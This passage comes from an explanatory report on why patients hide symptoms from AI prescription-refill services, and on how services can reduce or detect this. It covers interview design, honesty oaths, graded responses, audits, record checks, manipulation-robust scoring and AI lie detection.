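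Order can matter too. Interviewers often begin with easy factual questions and leave sensitive ones until the person is used to talking. A service that needs honest answers also has a reason to finish the interview before announcing a decision, because stopping early could reveal which answer disqualified someone. But a long interview gives people more time to get tired or start clicking through.

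The comparisons above support the reasoning behind these techniques, but none varied the wording or order of a screening question while access depended on the answer. They therefore can't show how much any of the techniques would reduce concealment when people must answer questions to get a refill.

### Follow-up questions from an AI interviewer

A form asks everyone the same questions, but an AI interviewer can respond to what a person has just said. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to text chats with either an AI or a human interviewer. The students described one time they needed help with their studies and got it, and another time they needed help but didn't ask.

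| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Average text from the student, in characters | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Average length of one answer, in characters | 112 | 150 |
| Median duration, in minutes | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| Average detail in the answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped at least one question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI drew 65% more text in about the same time because it asked more questions. It took about 3 seconds to produce each question, compared with 39 for a human. The individual answers it received were shorter and slightly less detailed, but both differences could be due to chance. Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions, so the total amount of text partly reflects a limit the researchers chose. They also used a small model, far weaker than those available in December 2026.

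The study did not measure concealment. The students had nothing to gain by hiding anything, and the researchers had no independent account of what had happened to the students. More text might contain more disclosures or just more words about the same ones.

Follow-up questions seem most useful for partial answers. The woman who told her therapist about suicidal thoughts, but not how serious her intentions were, had given the therapist something to ask about. A patient who answers "no" gives an AI interviewer much less to follow up on. The AI could reword the question and ask again, but a patient who had told the truth might feel accused.

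The skipped questions may matter more to a refill service than the extra text. Guven and colleagues suggest that declining to answer a machine may feel less awkward, that students may have treated the chat as a survey, or that the AI's repeated probing may have worn them out. Only five students skipped questions, too few to tell which explanation was right. A skipped question is more useful than a false "no" because the service can see that an answer is missing and ask a clinician to follow up. But if skipping delays the refill as much as answering "yes" does, people who would have skipped have a reason to answer "no" instead.

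Developers could easily improve an AI interviewer without making anyone more honest. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers with 450 people and compared the results with simulated interviews. Its measures included how much relevant material people provided, how well the interviewer adapted, how many leading questions it asked and how comfortable people felt. Counting leading questions is useful for a screening chat, where "You haven't had any side effects, have you?" encourages people to say "no". But these scores don't measure whether an answer is true. The simulated participants varied in their willingness to share sensitive information, but they didn't risk losing a refill by sharing it.

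A warmer manner has a similar limitation. Qin, Nan and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, pooled experiments on health chatbots that showed empathy, made small talk or used other social skills. People rated these chatbots 0.45 standard deviations higher. The effects on chatbot use and on people's health were smaller and could be due to chance. The review did not examine honesty as an outcome.

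### Asking people to promise honesty

Many forms ask people to sign a declaration that their answers are true. For several years, a popular recommendation was to move the signature from the bottom of the form to the top, so that people would think about honesty before answering. This recommendation came from a 2012 article reporting two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment in which 13,488 insurance customers reported their cars' mileage.

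Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, tested this recommendation in six new studies with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first. One study repeated the 2012 article's first laboratory experiment with 1,235 participants. The team included all five researchers who wrote the 2012 article, and they also acknowledged a serious problem in its insurance data. Before the experiment began, cars in one group had already travelled about 15,000 miles more on average than cars in the other, a gap that random assignment of so many customers should not produce. The journal retracted the 2012 article in September 2021, according to Mazar (2023), who co-wrote it.

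Kristal and colleagues tested only where to put a signature. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) tested whether a promise of honesty helps at all, using an online experiment with 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax. The researchers, who knew the true incomes, randomly assigned people to one of 21 honesty oaths or to none. Ten of the oaths significantly improved tax compliance.

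| What participants agreed to | Average share of income reported | Participants who misreported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To be honest in order to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| To provide honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, after reading that 89% of people in similar studies were honest | 86.7% | 23.4% |
| The same, with an acknowledgement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
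| To provide honest information when reporting income from the task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

The best oath named the exact thing that people might lie about. Like a specific question, it made it harder for them to tell themselves that a false answer didn't count. Appeals to trust had almost no effect. Retyping the oath worked no better than ticking a box, and taking it just before reporting helped only slightly more than taking it earlier. Experts failed to predict which oaths would work best, so a service would do better to test its wording than to rely on advice.

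If one sentence produced the same proportional drop in dishonesty at a refill service, concealment in the earlier example would fall from 40% to about 24%. The screening question would then catch 34 patients instead of 27, out of the 45 it would catch if everyone answered honestly.

It is probably too optimistic. The best of 21 results is likely to be partly luck, and after allowing for this, Zickfeld and colleagues estimated a small effect of 0.17 standard deviations. Their figures also imply that the average participant owed only about 20 pence in tax. *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, in Scientific American, explains that participants could lie without consequence and knew that the tax would go to the Red Cross. Someone who fears losing a medicine has far more to gain by lying, and no charity loses out. An oath raises m but does not reduce that gain.

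A refill service could also explain why the answer matters, for instance by saying that a certain side effect makes the drug dangerous. This would raise H, the harm a patient expects from an unsafe approval, instead of appealing to guilt. It might persuade someone who underestimates the danger to answer honestly, but it would also reveal which answer stops the refill.

### Controlling what a chatbot keeps

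Some people withhold information because of what might happen to the record. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2025) report a British survey of 1,287 people about sexual health chatbots. Most said they would be comfortable disclosing sensitive information, and anonymity was key to their willingness to use such a chatbot. A refill service can't offer anonymity because it has to know whose prescription it is renewing.

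It could still limit the details it keeps. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews. They randomly assigned people to submit the transcript as it stood, edit it freely first, or edit it with help from AI. The AI highlighted potentially identifying details and offered to replace them with a label or something vaguer, such as "young adult" for an exact age. Participants could accept or ignore each suggestion.

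People who had the AI's help removed 41.2% of the identifying details. Those who edited freely ended up with 2.6% more identifying details than they started with, because some added information. Answer quality and comfort with sharing did not differ significantly between the groups. Both editing groups also felt about equally in control of their privacy, so people's sense of control was a poor measure of how much they had protected themselves.

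The experiment is good evidence that AI can help people remove names and places. It doesn't show that people disclose more when they know they can edit later. Everyone in the editing groups knew from the start that they could edit, but they reported feeling no more comfortable than the others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the topic was only moderately sensitive and that the stakes were lower than with medical conditions or illegal activity.

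Copying the tool into a refill service could do harm because health information was one of the categories it highlighted, and a patient might blur a symptom that the clinician needs to see. A safer version would preserve the medical answers used for the decision and remove other details from any copies the company keeps for research or training. That might reduce R for patients who worry about the company's files, but not for those who worry about the clinician reading their answers.

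### Changing what follows a "yes"

In the earlier example, 55 of the 85 points in favour of concealing come from access, 20 from the patient's fear of hospital and 10 from embarrassment. She will tell the truth if the total falls below 45. The table shows how three changes to the consequences might affect her decision.

| Change | Assumed effect | Total in favour of concealing |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85 |
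| A two-week supply while a clinician reviews the case | Worth 30 points to her if the clinician then refuses the refill | 67 |
| A range of responses, with refusal as a last resort | a_h rises from 40% to 70% | 55 |
| A quick call from a clinician, explained in advance | R falls from 20 to 10 | 75 |
| All three | All of the above | 36 |

The changes in this example are enough only in combination. The numbers are invented, and the Utah pilot programs have published nothing that would test them. The closest evidence is what people say they would do. Many French aircraft pilots said they would report symptoms under a procedure that could not affect their careers, and nearly half of the therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts said they would be more open if the threat of hospitalization were lower.

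#### A short bridging supply

A bridging supply shrinks the access term, (a_c − a_h)V, because an honest patient no longer risks running out of the drug during the review. It also limits how much medicine a person at risk has at home. It suits a patient who reports low mood, since stopping an antidepressant suddenly might make things worse. It is a bad response to a dangerous side effect, because even two more weeks on the drug could cause harm.

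The supply has to last longer than the wait for a clinician. Legion's urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, which could mean three working days if the company counts eight hours a day. The service would also need to limit repeat supplies, or a patient could keep using them to avoid completing a review.

#### Graded responses

A service that can only approve or refuse gives patients a strong reason to withhold anything that might lead to a refusal. A service could instead renew for a shorter period, ask for a blood test within a month, or arrange a call while the renewal goes ahead. Doctronic's software can already renew for 30, 60 or 90 days, so it could give 30 days to someone who reports a mild new side effect. Options like these raise a_h if patients know about them before they answer.

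More grades of response also create more thresholds where a patient can gain by shading an answer. A patient with severe symptoms may call them moderate to get the milder response. That is still better than denying them, because a clinician at least learns that there is a problem. Each small lie also gains the patient less, so one who dislikes lying has less reason to do it.

#### A quick human contact

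A quick call shortens the delay that follows a "yes", so patients lose less by giving that answer. It may also reduce R if patients know who will call and what that person will ask. But people who prefer software because they feel less judged by it may see the call as a penalty.

Who calls may matter as much as how soon they call. In *Suicide risk communication and intervention preferences for veterans and service members*, 10.5% of participants would trust a general medical provider enough to share suicidal thoughts, compared with 51.1% who would trust military friends. But clinicians in *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* said that some clients worried about being judged by other service members and veterans. A service could therefore let patients choose whether their caller has military experience.

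Having a mental health professional does not ensure that people disclose suicidal thoughts. In *Non-disclosing youth*, all the participants had such a professional and had thought about suicide in the past year, but 39% had not told the professional. But if reporting severe symptoms brings a same-day call while everyone else waits a week, patients who want to be seen sooner have a reason to exaggerate, as some users of British GP forms did.

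#### A separate safety conversation

The most radical change is to separate the sensitive question from the access decision. The chatbot would process the refill, and the patient could talk about suicidal thoughts with a clinician who has no say in whether the refill is approved. The patient would get the same refill whatever they told the clinician, so the access term would be zero in that conversation. Only R and e would remain as reasons to conceal.

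Separating a question from the access decision works best when the answer should change a patient's care but not their access. A clinician may well want someone with suicidal thoughts to stay on an antidepressant and get extra help. But if the patient reveals a side effect that makes the drug unsafe, the clinician has to either use that answer in the renewal decision or allow a dangerous renewal. A service could therefore separate some questions from the decision but not others.

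### What a system that escalates can promise

A service can't truthfully promise to keep an answer secret if it must send that answer to a clinician. The evidence suggests that telling people about this limit has some drawbacks, since a warning could discourage disclosure, but that saying nothing may be worse.

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) reports a randomised trial with 562 students at three Californian high schools. Each student heard a recorded visit to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Of those who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard neither.

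After the complete promise, 72% of students said they would return to the doctor, compared with 62% after the promise with exceptions and 53% when the doctor did not mention confidentiality. These are only intentions, because the students were judging a recording and did not have to disclose anything. The trial also tested teenagers, who often worry that a doctor will tell their parents. Such promises may affect the fears of an adult seeking a refill differently.

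Many patients don't know the limits of confidentiality. According to *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of young people, even brief conversations about the subject appear to make adolescents more willing to disclose sensitive matters. It cites a study by Zucker and colleagues in which most adolescents had never had such a conversation with their mental health provider.

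A refill chatbot could make a narrower promise that it can keep. For example, it could tell patients that a clinician will read a "yes" within a day, that their current supply will continue in the meantime, and that the clinician will involve other people without consent only if someone's life is in immediate danger. Each part addresses a particular fear. The service has to be sure it can do all of this, including at weekends. Patients return for refills every few months, and one who gets an unexpected police visit after answering "yes" has good reason to answer "no" next time.

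Patients may not believe even a true promise. A promise about consequences can reduce R, but it does little to reduce shame. This may be why the British personnel who gave their names in Fear and colleagues' study still reported less.

### Estimating concealment without identifying anyone

A service that makes these changes needs to know whether they work, but it can't simply ask its users whether they lied. Randomised response, a method Stanley Warner published in 1965, can estimate how common a sensitive behaviour is without revealing who does it.

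Suppose a refill service wants to know how many of its patients missed a dose last week. Each patient privately draws one of ten cards. Seven read "I missed a dose last week" and three read "I did not miss a dose last week." The patient reports only "yes" if the statement on the card is true or "no" if it is false. A "yes" could come from someone who missed a dose and drew the first statement, or from someone who missed none and drew the second.

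Let π be the share of patients who missed a dose and p the chance of drawing the first statement, here 0.7. (This p is not the chance of getting caught in the inequality.) The expected share of "yes" answers is:

pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

If 38% of patients answer "yes", the service can work backwards:

π = (0.38 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.08 ÷ 0.4 = 20%

Now suppose only 12% of patients admit to a missed dose in the refill interview. If the two groups are alike, about 40% of those who missed a dose did not report it. If the interview figure rises to 16% after the service introduces a bridging supply, that share has halved. Some of these patients may have forgotten, but forgetting should affect both answers about equally.

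The privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 patients, the 20% estimate has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The method becomes impractical for something rare. If 5% of patients have suicidal thoughts, the service would need about 52,000 patients to estimate that figure to within one point. The method would also be a poor choice ethically, because nobody could identify and help the patients in danger.

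The estimate also depends on patients following the instructions. If one patient in ten says "no" regardless of the card, the share of "yes" answers falls from 38% to 34.2%, and the estimate drops from 20% to 10.5%. Patients may do this if they don't trust the method. They have particular reason to distrust it when the chatbot draws the card, because it could record which one it drew. Letting them use real cards or their own coin is therefore better.

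A service can't use randomised response to decide individual cases. Of the 1,000 patients in the example, 200 missed a dose and 140 of them answer "yes", but so do 240 of the 800 who missed none. If the service escalated everyone who said "yes", 63% of the patients it delayed would have missed no doses, and it would still overlook 60 who had missed one. Patients would also soon learn that they could lose the refill by answering "yes", and the method would no longer make it safe to answer honestly.

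## Checking answers against records, tests and audits

To decide whether to believe a particular patient, a refill service needs evidence that the patient doesn't control.

| Source | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy record | Which drugs the patient collected, when and at what dose | Whether the patient took them, mood, side effects, new diagnoses |
| Full health record | Diagnoses, test results, hospital stays | Anything the patient never told a clinician, or that has changed since the last visit |
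| Laboratory test | A measurable condition, such as poor kidney function | Suicidal thoughts and many side effects |
| Follow-up call | Whether the patient gives the same answer once the refill is no longer at stake | Whether either answer is true |
| Later events, such as hospital admissions | Roughly how many answers in a large group were false | Which people gave them |

A pharmacy record can contradict a patient's answer. A patient who collects a 30-day supply every 45 days, and has no other source, can't be taking a full dose on more than two-thirds of days. But a patient who collects every supply on time may still not take the pills.

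### What a full health record would add

In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should need a patient's full electronic health record before renewing a prescription. The office called such a record "a clinical narrative", unlike the pharmacy data Doctronic already receives.

A full record may contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, hospital discharge summaries and new diagnoses. One of the office's examples was a patient on a common type of antidepressant who was later diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsuitable. A record may also show that a doctor stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active at the pharmacy, or that a doctor suspects the patient isn't taking a prescribed drug.

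Medical records can reveal a false answer only if a clinician has found out the truth. In the Levy surveys, more than a third of the people with suicidal thoughts had at some time avoided telling a clinician about them. If a patient also denied the thoughts at the clinic, the record would appear to confirm the false answer.

The office set out three options. Under Option A, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the record from another provider or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. Under Option B, Doctronic would have to recommend these steps on the patient's first or second visit, but a patient could decline, give a reason and still get the refill. Option C would change nothing.

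The office recommended Option B. It judged that Option A would add little safety, because the drug list already excludes the medicines for which recent test results matter most and a physician still reviews every renewal in the first phase. Option A would also restrict access for people who have no regular doctor. Estimates of the share of adults without a primary care provider range from 9.7% to about 25% nationally, and the share in Utah is 22.1%.

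Conventional care also often proceeds without a full record. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. But the office conceded that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's service is for.

Option B does little to stop deliberate concealment, because a patient with something to hide can decline. Doctronic could treat a refusal as a warning sign, but most refusals would probably be innocent. Suppose 220 of 1,000 patients have no record to retrieve and 80 refuse on principle. Another 40 have a diagnosis that would block the refill, and 30 of them refuse in order to hide it. If the service escalated all 330, it would delay 300 people with nothing to hide in order to catch 30.

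### Why physician agreement can't reveal concealment

The physician review that the office points to is a weak defence against concealment, because physicians rely on the same false answers as the software. If both make the same mistake as a result, it is counted as agreement in the pilot.

Concealment can raise the agreement rate. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 patients have suicidal thoughts, and the question would identify 45 of them if everyone answered honestly. Suppose physicians overrule 1% of the software's approvals and 30% of its escalations. The 30% is close to the share of escalations that Doctronic's reviewers called overly cautious.

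| How many of the 45 conceal | Patients escalated | Patients with suicidal thoughts approved | Physician agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 5 | 97.1% |
| 18 | 46 | 23 | 97.7% |
| All 45 | 19 | 50 | 98.4% |

Legion's software has to agree with physicians more than 98% of the time in its first phase. With these figures, it would miss that target if every patient answered honestly, but meet it if every patient the question could have caught lied. Concealment raises the agreement rate because it reduces the number of escalations, which physicians overrule more often than approvals. If physicians overruled only the needless escalations, the agreement rate would barely change however many patients concealed their thoughts.

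The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, made a broader version of this criticism in a letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board. The college wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that the software is safe to use independently, and it asked for evaluations of whether the software misses clinically significant problems. Agreement rates can't detect a concealed symptom, though the college was not writing about concealment in particular.

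Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait* reassures patients by citing a study of 500 encounters in which clinicians agreed with 99.2% of the software's treatment plans. The encounters were not prescription renewals in Utah, and the figure measures how often clinicians would have chosen the same plan, not whether patients told the truth.

### Checking the people the software approved

A service that followed Townsend's principle of checking the answers that bring a reward would check some of the patients the software approved. If it picked them at random, it could also estimate how common concealment is.

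A refill service could have a clinician call a random sample of approved patients a day or two after the prescription goes out. After explaining that the answers will not cancel the refill, the clinician would ask about suicidal thoughts again. In the example where 18 patients conceal, the software approves 954 people, 23 of whom have suicidal thoughts. A sample of 300 would include about seven of them. If half of them admitted the thoughts on the phone, the service would find three or four people who needed help.

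That would be enough to show a problem but not to measure it precisely. Some people would repeat the false answer because they are ashamed or afraid of hospital, so the count would probably be too low. A changed answer also wouldn't prove that the patient lied, because they may have misread the original question or felt worse since.

Laboratory tests give firmer evidence when a laboratory can measure the danger, as with the blood test that reveals drinking in transplant patients. The Utah office proposed combining tests with questions for some riskier drugs on Doctronic's list. Patients taking apixaban or rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, would need current laboratory results on file before a refill and would see a physician after about 90 days. The chatbot would also ask about signs of bleeding and planned surgery before every refill, and any "yes" would go to a physician. The tests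 can reveal failing kidneys, but the service would still rely on patients to report unusual bruising or a planned operation.

### How often an audit would have to catch people

Audits can also deter false answers if people lose something when they are caught. The patient in the earlier inequality thought that if she denied her suicidal thoughts, she had a 95% chance of getting the refill and a 5% chance of getting caught. Suppose getting caught would cost her both the refill and the use of the service, each worth 100 points to her. A higher chance of detection then lowers what she gains by concealing and raises what she risks. At 25%, both sides of the inequality equal 65 points, so she tells the truth if she thinks the chance of detection is above 25%.

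No check catches every false denial. If follow-up calls caught half of the false denials among the patients called, the service would have to call more than half of the patients it approved, and tell patients this before they answered, to deter false denials. If the service also wrongly accused 2% of the honest patients it called, about ten people in every 500 called would lose access.

For suicidal thoughts, phone calls that carry no penalty for admitting the truth therefore seem better. They would deter few people from hiding such thoughts, but they could measure concealment and find some of those who need help.

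### Whether people know how the check works

*Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (Protte and Djawadi, 2025) tested whether people lie more when a machine checks their answers, and whether knowing the odds of being checked makes a difference. In the experiment, 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany each privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One winner per session received €15 times the number they reported. Unknown to the students, 95 of the 100 cards were twos, so the researchers could identify individual liars.

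Reporting a higher number raised the chance of a check, to 60% for a 6, and a bigger lie was more likely to bring a penalty. A student who drew a 2 and claimed a 6 had a 40% chance overall of getting €15 instead of €90. That lie earned €60 on average, compared with €30 for the truth, so lying was still profitable on average despite the audit.

In some sessions, an experimenter ran the checks by drawing numbered balls, while in others a computer ran them with the same odds. Some students knew all the rules, while others knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to cut the payment.

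| Who checked, and whether students knew the rules | Students | Honest | Told a smaller lie | Claimed a 6 | Average overstatement among liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, known rules | 48 | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 2.26 |
| Machine, known rules | 41 | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% | 2.40 |
| Human, unknown rules | 43 | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% | 3.06 |
| Machine, unknown rules | 38 | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% | 3.73 |

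When students knew the rules, the size of their lies to the human and to the machine did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). When the rules were hidden, they told larger lies to the machine than to the human (p = 0.044). Hiding the rules made lies to both larger, but the increase was greater with the machine. The share of students who lied did not differ significantly among the four groups.

Those tests of size cover only the 82 students who lied. The auditor may also have affected who chose to lie, which could distort the comparison. But the gap under unknown rules remained when Protte and Djawadi included the honest students (p = 0.03). A bigger concern is that each version with unknown rules ran in only two sessions, so something unusual about one session could have influenced the result.

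Protte and Djawadi suggest that people who don't know the odds choose either complete honesty or the biggest possible lie, because they can't tell whether a smaller lie would be safer. That doesn't explain why the machine made such a difference. Most students thought humans were more error-prone than machines, which should have led to bolder lies when a human did the checking.

Refill patients in Utah are most like the students who faced a machine with unknown rules. However, a yes-or-no question, such as one about suicidal thoughts, doesn't allow larger or smaller lies, so the relevant measure is how many people lie. In the experiment, 58% lied to the machine under unknown rules and 40% lied to the human, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. The finding about the size of lies is more relevant to benefit forms that ask for an amount, such as monthly income or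 days unable to work. An agency that uses software to audit such forms might get smaller lies if it explained how the audits work, at least when lying is still profitable despite the audits.

### Scoring rules that allow for manipulation

An agency can also design a scoring formula on the assumption that people will try to manipulate it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this idea in Kenya, where many lenders use applicants' phone data to decide who gets a small loan.

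In their model, a formula pays a person β for each unit of some behaviour, such as sending a text. The more people depart from their usual habits, the more each further change costs them. They therefore change the behaviour by:

β ÷ c

where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. If a formula pays 6 cents a text and c is 2, a person sends three extra texts. If c is 0.5, the same person sends 12.

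Some people can change their behaviour more easily than others, so the designer can't correct for extra texts by subtracting the same number from everyone. A high score may come from a high income or from skill at manipulating the formula. A robust formula therefore puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change, even if they were the best predictors before people had a reason to change them.

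Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the app paid people to change one behaviour, for example by offering 12 shillings for each incoming call. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. The researchers used these results to build robust formulas for guessing characteristics such as income and intelligence.

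The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. They randomly varied whether the app used a standard or a robust formula and whether people could see the formula. The robust income formula cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters and ignored incoming texts. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics.

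| Formula | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula increased its error by 23%. The robust formula, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard formula. These estimates changed with revisions to the analysis, but in every version the robust formula lost less accuracy when people could see it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported corresponding figures of 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reported 17% and 6%.

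People who could not see the formula often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. About 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction, though many of these estimates were imprecise. When people could see the formula, about 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction. Secrecy made manipulation harder here, but a robust formula recovered more than half of the accuracy lost by disclosing the formula.

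The experiment measured behaviour such as sending texts, which takes at least some effort, whereas answers to questions can be easier to change. The 2020 version of the paper cites a finding by Banerjee and colleagues that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. If applicants can change an answer without effort or penalty, a formula designed to withstand manipulation will give it almost no weight.

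A benefit programme like Mexico's could rely less on whether a household reports owning a video recorder and more on things that are hard to hide, such as the number of rooms. A refill service still has to ask about suicidal thoughts, even though people can lie about them, because no record of phone calls or pharmacy visits could replace the question.

A service would also struggle to measure how easily patients change their answers, because it could not reasonably pay them to lie about symptoms. In work described in an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) asked people hypothetical questions about how they would respond to payments. Formulas built from those answers were predicted to improve on the standard formula for guessing income, but not for guessing intelligence.

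### Estimating false answers from later events

If more applicants report a severe illness after a benefit begins, some may be exaggerating, but more people may also have fallen ill. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by using later events, such as hospital stays or death, that a real illness makes more likely but a false report doesn't.

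Suppose that before the benefit existed, 20% of people who reported the illness went into hospital within a year, compared with 5% of everyone else. The gap was 15 percentage points. After the benefit begins, only 14% of those who report it go into hospital, while the figure for everyone else is still 5%, so the gap falls to 9 points. In this simplified case, where the illness is equally dangerous for everyone:

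share of reports that are false = (15 − 9) ÷ 15 = 40%

If all the new reports had come from people who were actually ill, the gap would have stayed at 15 points. The full method also adjusts for differences between the groups, such as age and earlier illnesses.

Zapzalka and colleagues applied the method to American health insurers, not to individual applicants. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for sicker members, so they have a reason to record extra diagnoses. The researchers compared private insurers' data with data from the government's own insurance, which lacks this incentive, and used deaths as the later event. They studied people who had just switched from government to private insurance, because the government's data showed their earlier diagnoses.

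The estimated rates of false reporting were clearly above zero for two diagnoses that affected payments and not significantly different from zero for two that did not. The researchers had no independent count of the false diagnoses, so this contrast is their main evidence that the method works on real data. The method also recovered the true rate in simulated loan applications, where the researchers knew it. Software that looked for unusual cases failed in the simulation because the false applications looked like ordinary ones.

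A refill service would find the method hard to use. Suppose 20% of patients with suicidal thoughts, and 5% of other patients, are hospitalized within a year. In the example where 23 of the 954 approved patients have such thoughts, the cases missed through concealment or for other reasons raise the hospitalization rate among approved patients from 5% to only about 5.4%. Even if the service knew the 5% figure exactly, it would need about 29,000 approved patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

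The method also assumes that the condition has the same effect on later events in both sets of data. Patients who admit suicidal thoughts when requesting a refill get extra care. If that care keeps some of them out of hospital, the gap in hospital admissions between those who answer "yes" and those who answer "no" will shrink, and the service could mistake successful treatment for concealment. The service would also need comparison data from people who answered honestly, and shame makes such data hard to get.

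### What verification costs honest people

Verification burdens honest patients too. Patients without a regular doctor may have no useful record, however truthful they are. The Utah office noted that this group includes rural residents and people changing doctors, who may have the most to gain from easier prescription renewals. A free telehealth appointment would give them another option, but they would still have to wait for it.

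Delaying a prescription renewal can harm patients, so a service shouldn't assume that a refusal or delay is safe. The office cited an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking medicines as prescribed. Only some of those people lacked a refill, so the estimate doesn't measure how many deaths faster renewals would prevent.

Some honest patients may give up when a service asks for more proof. Suppose a new requirement stops 15 of the 23 unsafe approvals in the example, but 5% of the other 931 approved patients abandon their requests. About 47 people would go without a refill they should have had, roughly three for every unsafe approval prevented. That might be worthwhile for a drug that can cause serious bleeding, but much less so for an allergy spray.

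Economists sometimes defend such hurdles because people who don't need a benefit are less likely to put up with them. Björkegren and colleagues call this "self-targeting" in the 2020 version of their paper. The argument is weaker for medicine, because illness can make a hurdle harder to clear. A patient with severe depression may need a refill more than most and still not manage to find old records or book an appointment.

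Access to a full record also exposes much more than the service needs. A patient might willingly confirm a blood pressure reading but not want a refill company to see notes about an abortion or an old addiction. The service could limit this exposure by requesting only the facts that affect the renewal, such as recent diagnoses and test results for the drug. Even so, checking diagnoses could give some patients a reason to avoid doctors, as many pilots do.

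## Whether AI can tell from an interview that someone is concealing

If a refill service has no record or test to check an answer against, it may try to detect lies from the interview itself. Software could attempt this, or something close to it, in four ways.

| Task | What the software examines | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detection | The words, voice or face behind a statement | The statement resembles lies in earlier data |
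| Contradiction check | Two or more answers from the same interview | At least one of the answers is wrong |
| Symptom validity test | Answers to questions designed to expose feigning | The person may have overstated symptoms or not tried |
| Risk prediction | Medical history, or patterns in speech or writing | The person resembles others who later came to harm |

### Lie detection from words

People are poor at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review put human accuracy at about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Interviewers do better with methods that make lying more mentally demanding, such as asking for events in reverse order. A meta-analysis cited in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) found about 71% accuracy with these methods, compared with 56% in ordinary interviews.

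To build a text-based lie detector, developers collect statements labelled as true or false and convert them into numbers, such as how often each word appears. They then train a program to separate the two groups. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this work and pooled the results of 3,653 programs. The average accuracy, adjusted to a case where half the statements are lies, was 74.4%.

That is well above unaided human judgement, but much of the research has little in common with a refill interview. About 42% of the reports used fake reviews. In the most often reused dataset, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on Mechanical Turk, so a program could score well just by telling the two groups of writers apart. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

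Programs also did worse on unfamiliar material. Fewer than a quarter were tested on data from a separate source, and accuracy on that data was up to 4.7 percentage points lower. In some studies, a program trained on one kind of lie did no better than chance at detecting another.

Nearly two-thirds of the reports were about fabrication, in which people make up an account. Software can analyse the sentences in a fabricated account, which tends to include fewer details than an honest one. But a patient who hides suicidal thoughts may type only "no", just as an honest patient would. An AI interviewer could ask for more, but a short reply would not be good evidence of concealment, because someone who has never had such thoughts also has little to add.

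### Language models as lie detectors

General-purpose language models can judge a statement without special training. In Loconte and colleagues' pooled results, these models were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than simpler statistical programs. But the searches ended in March 2025, so the results are weak evidence about recent models.

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of lie detection by Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. The studies used more than 19,000 simulated judges (MSUToday, 2025). The model did best when judging what people said about their feelings toward friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time. Giving it the role of an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

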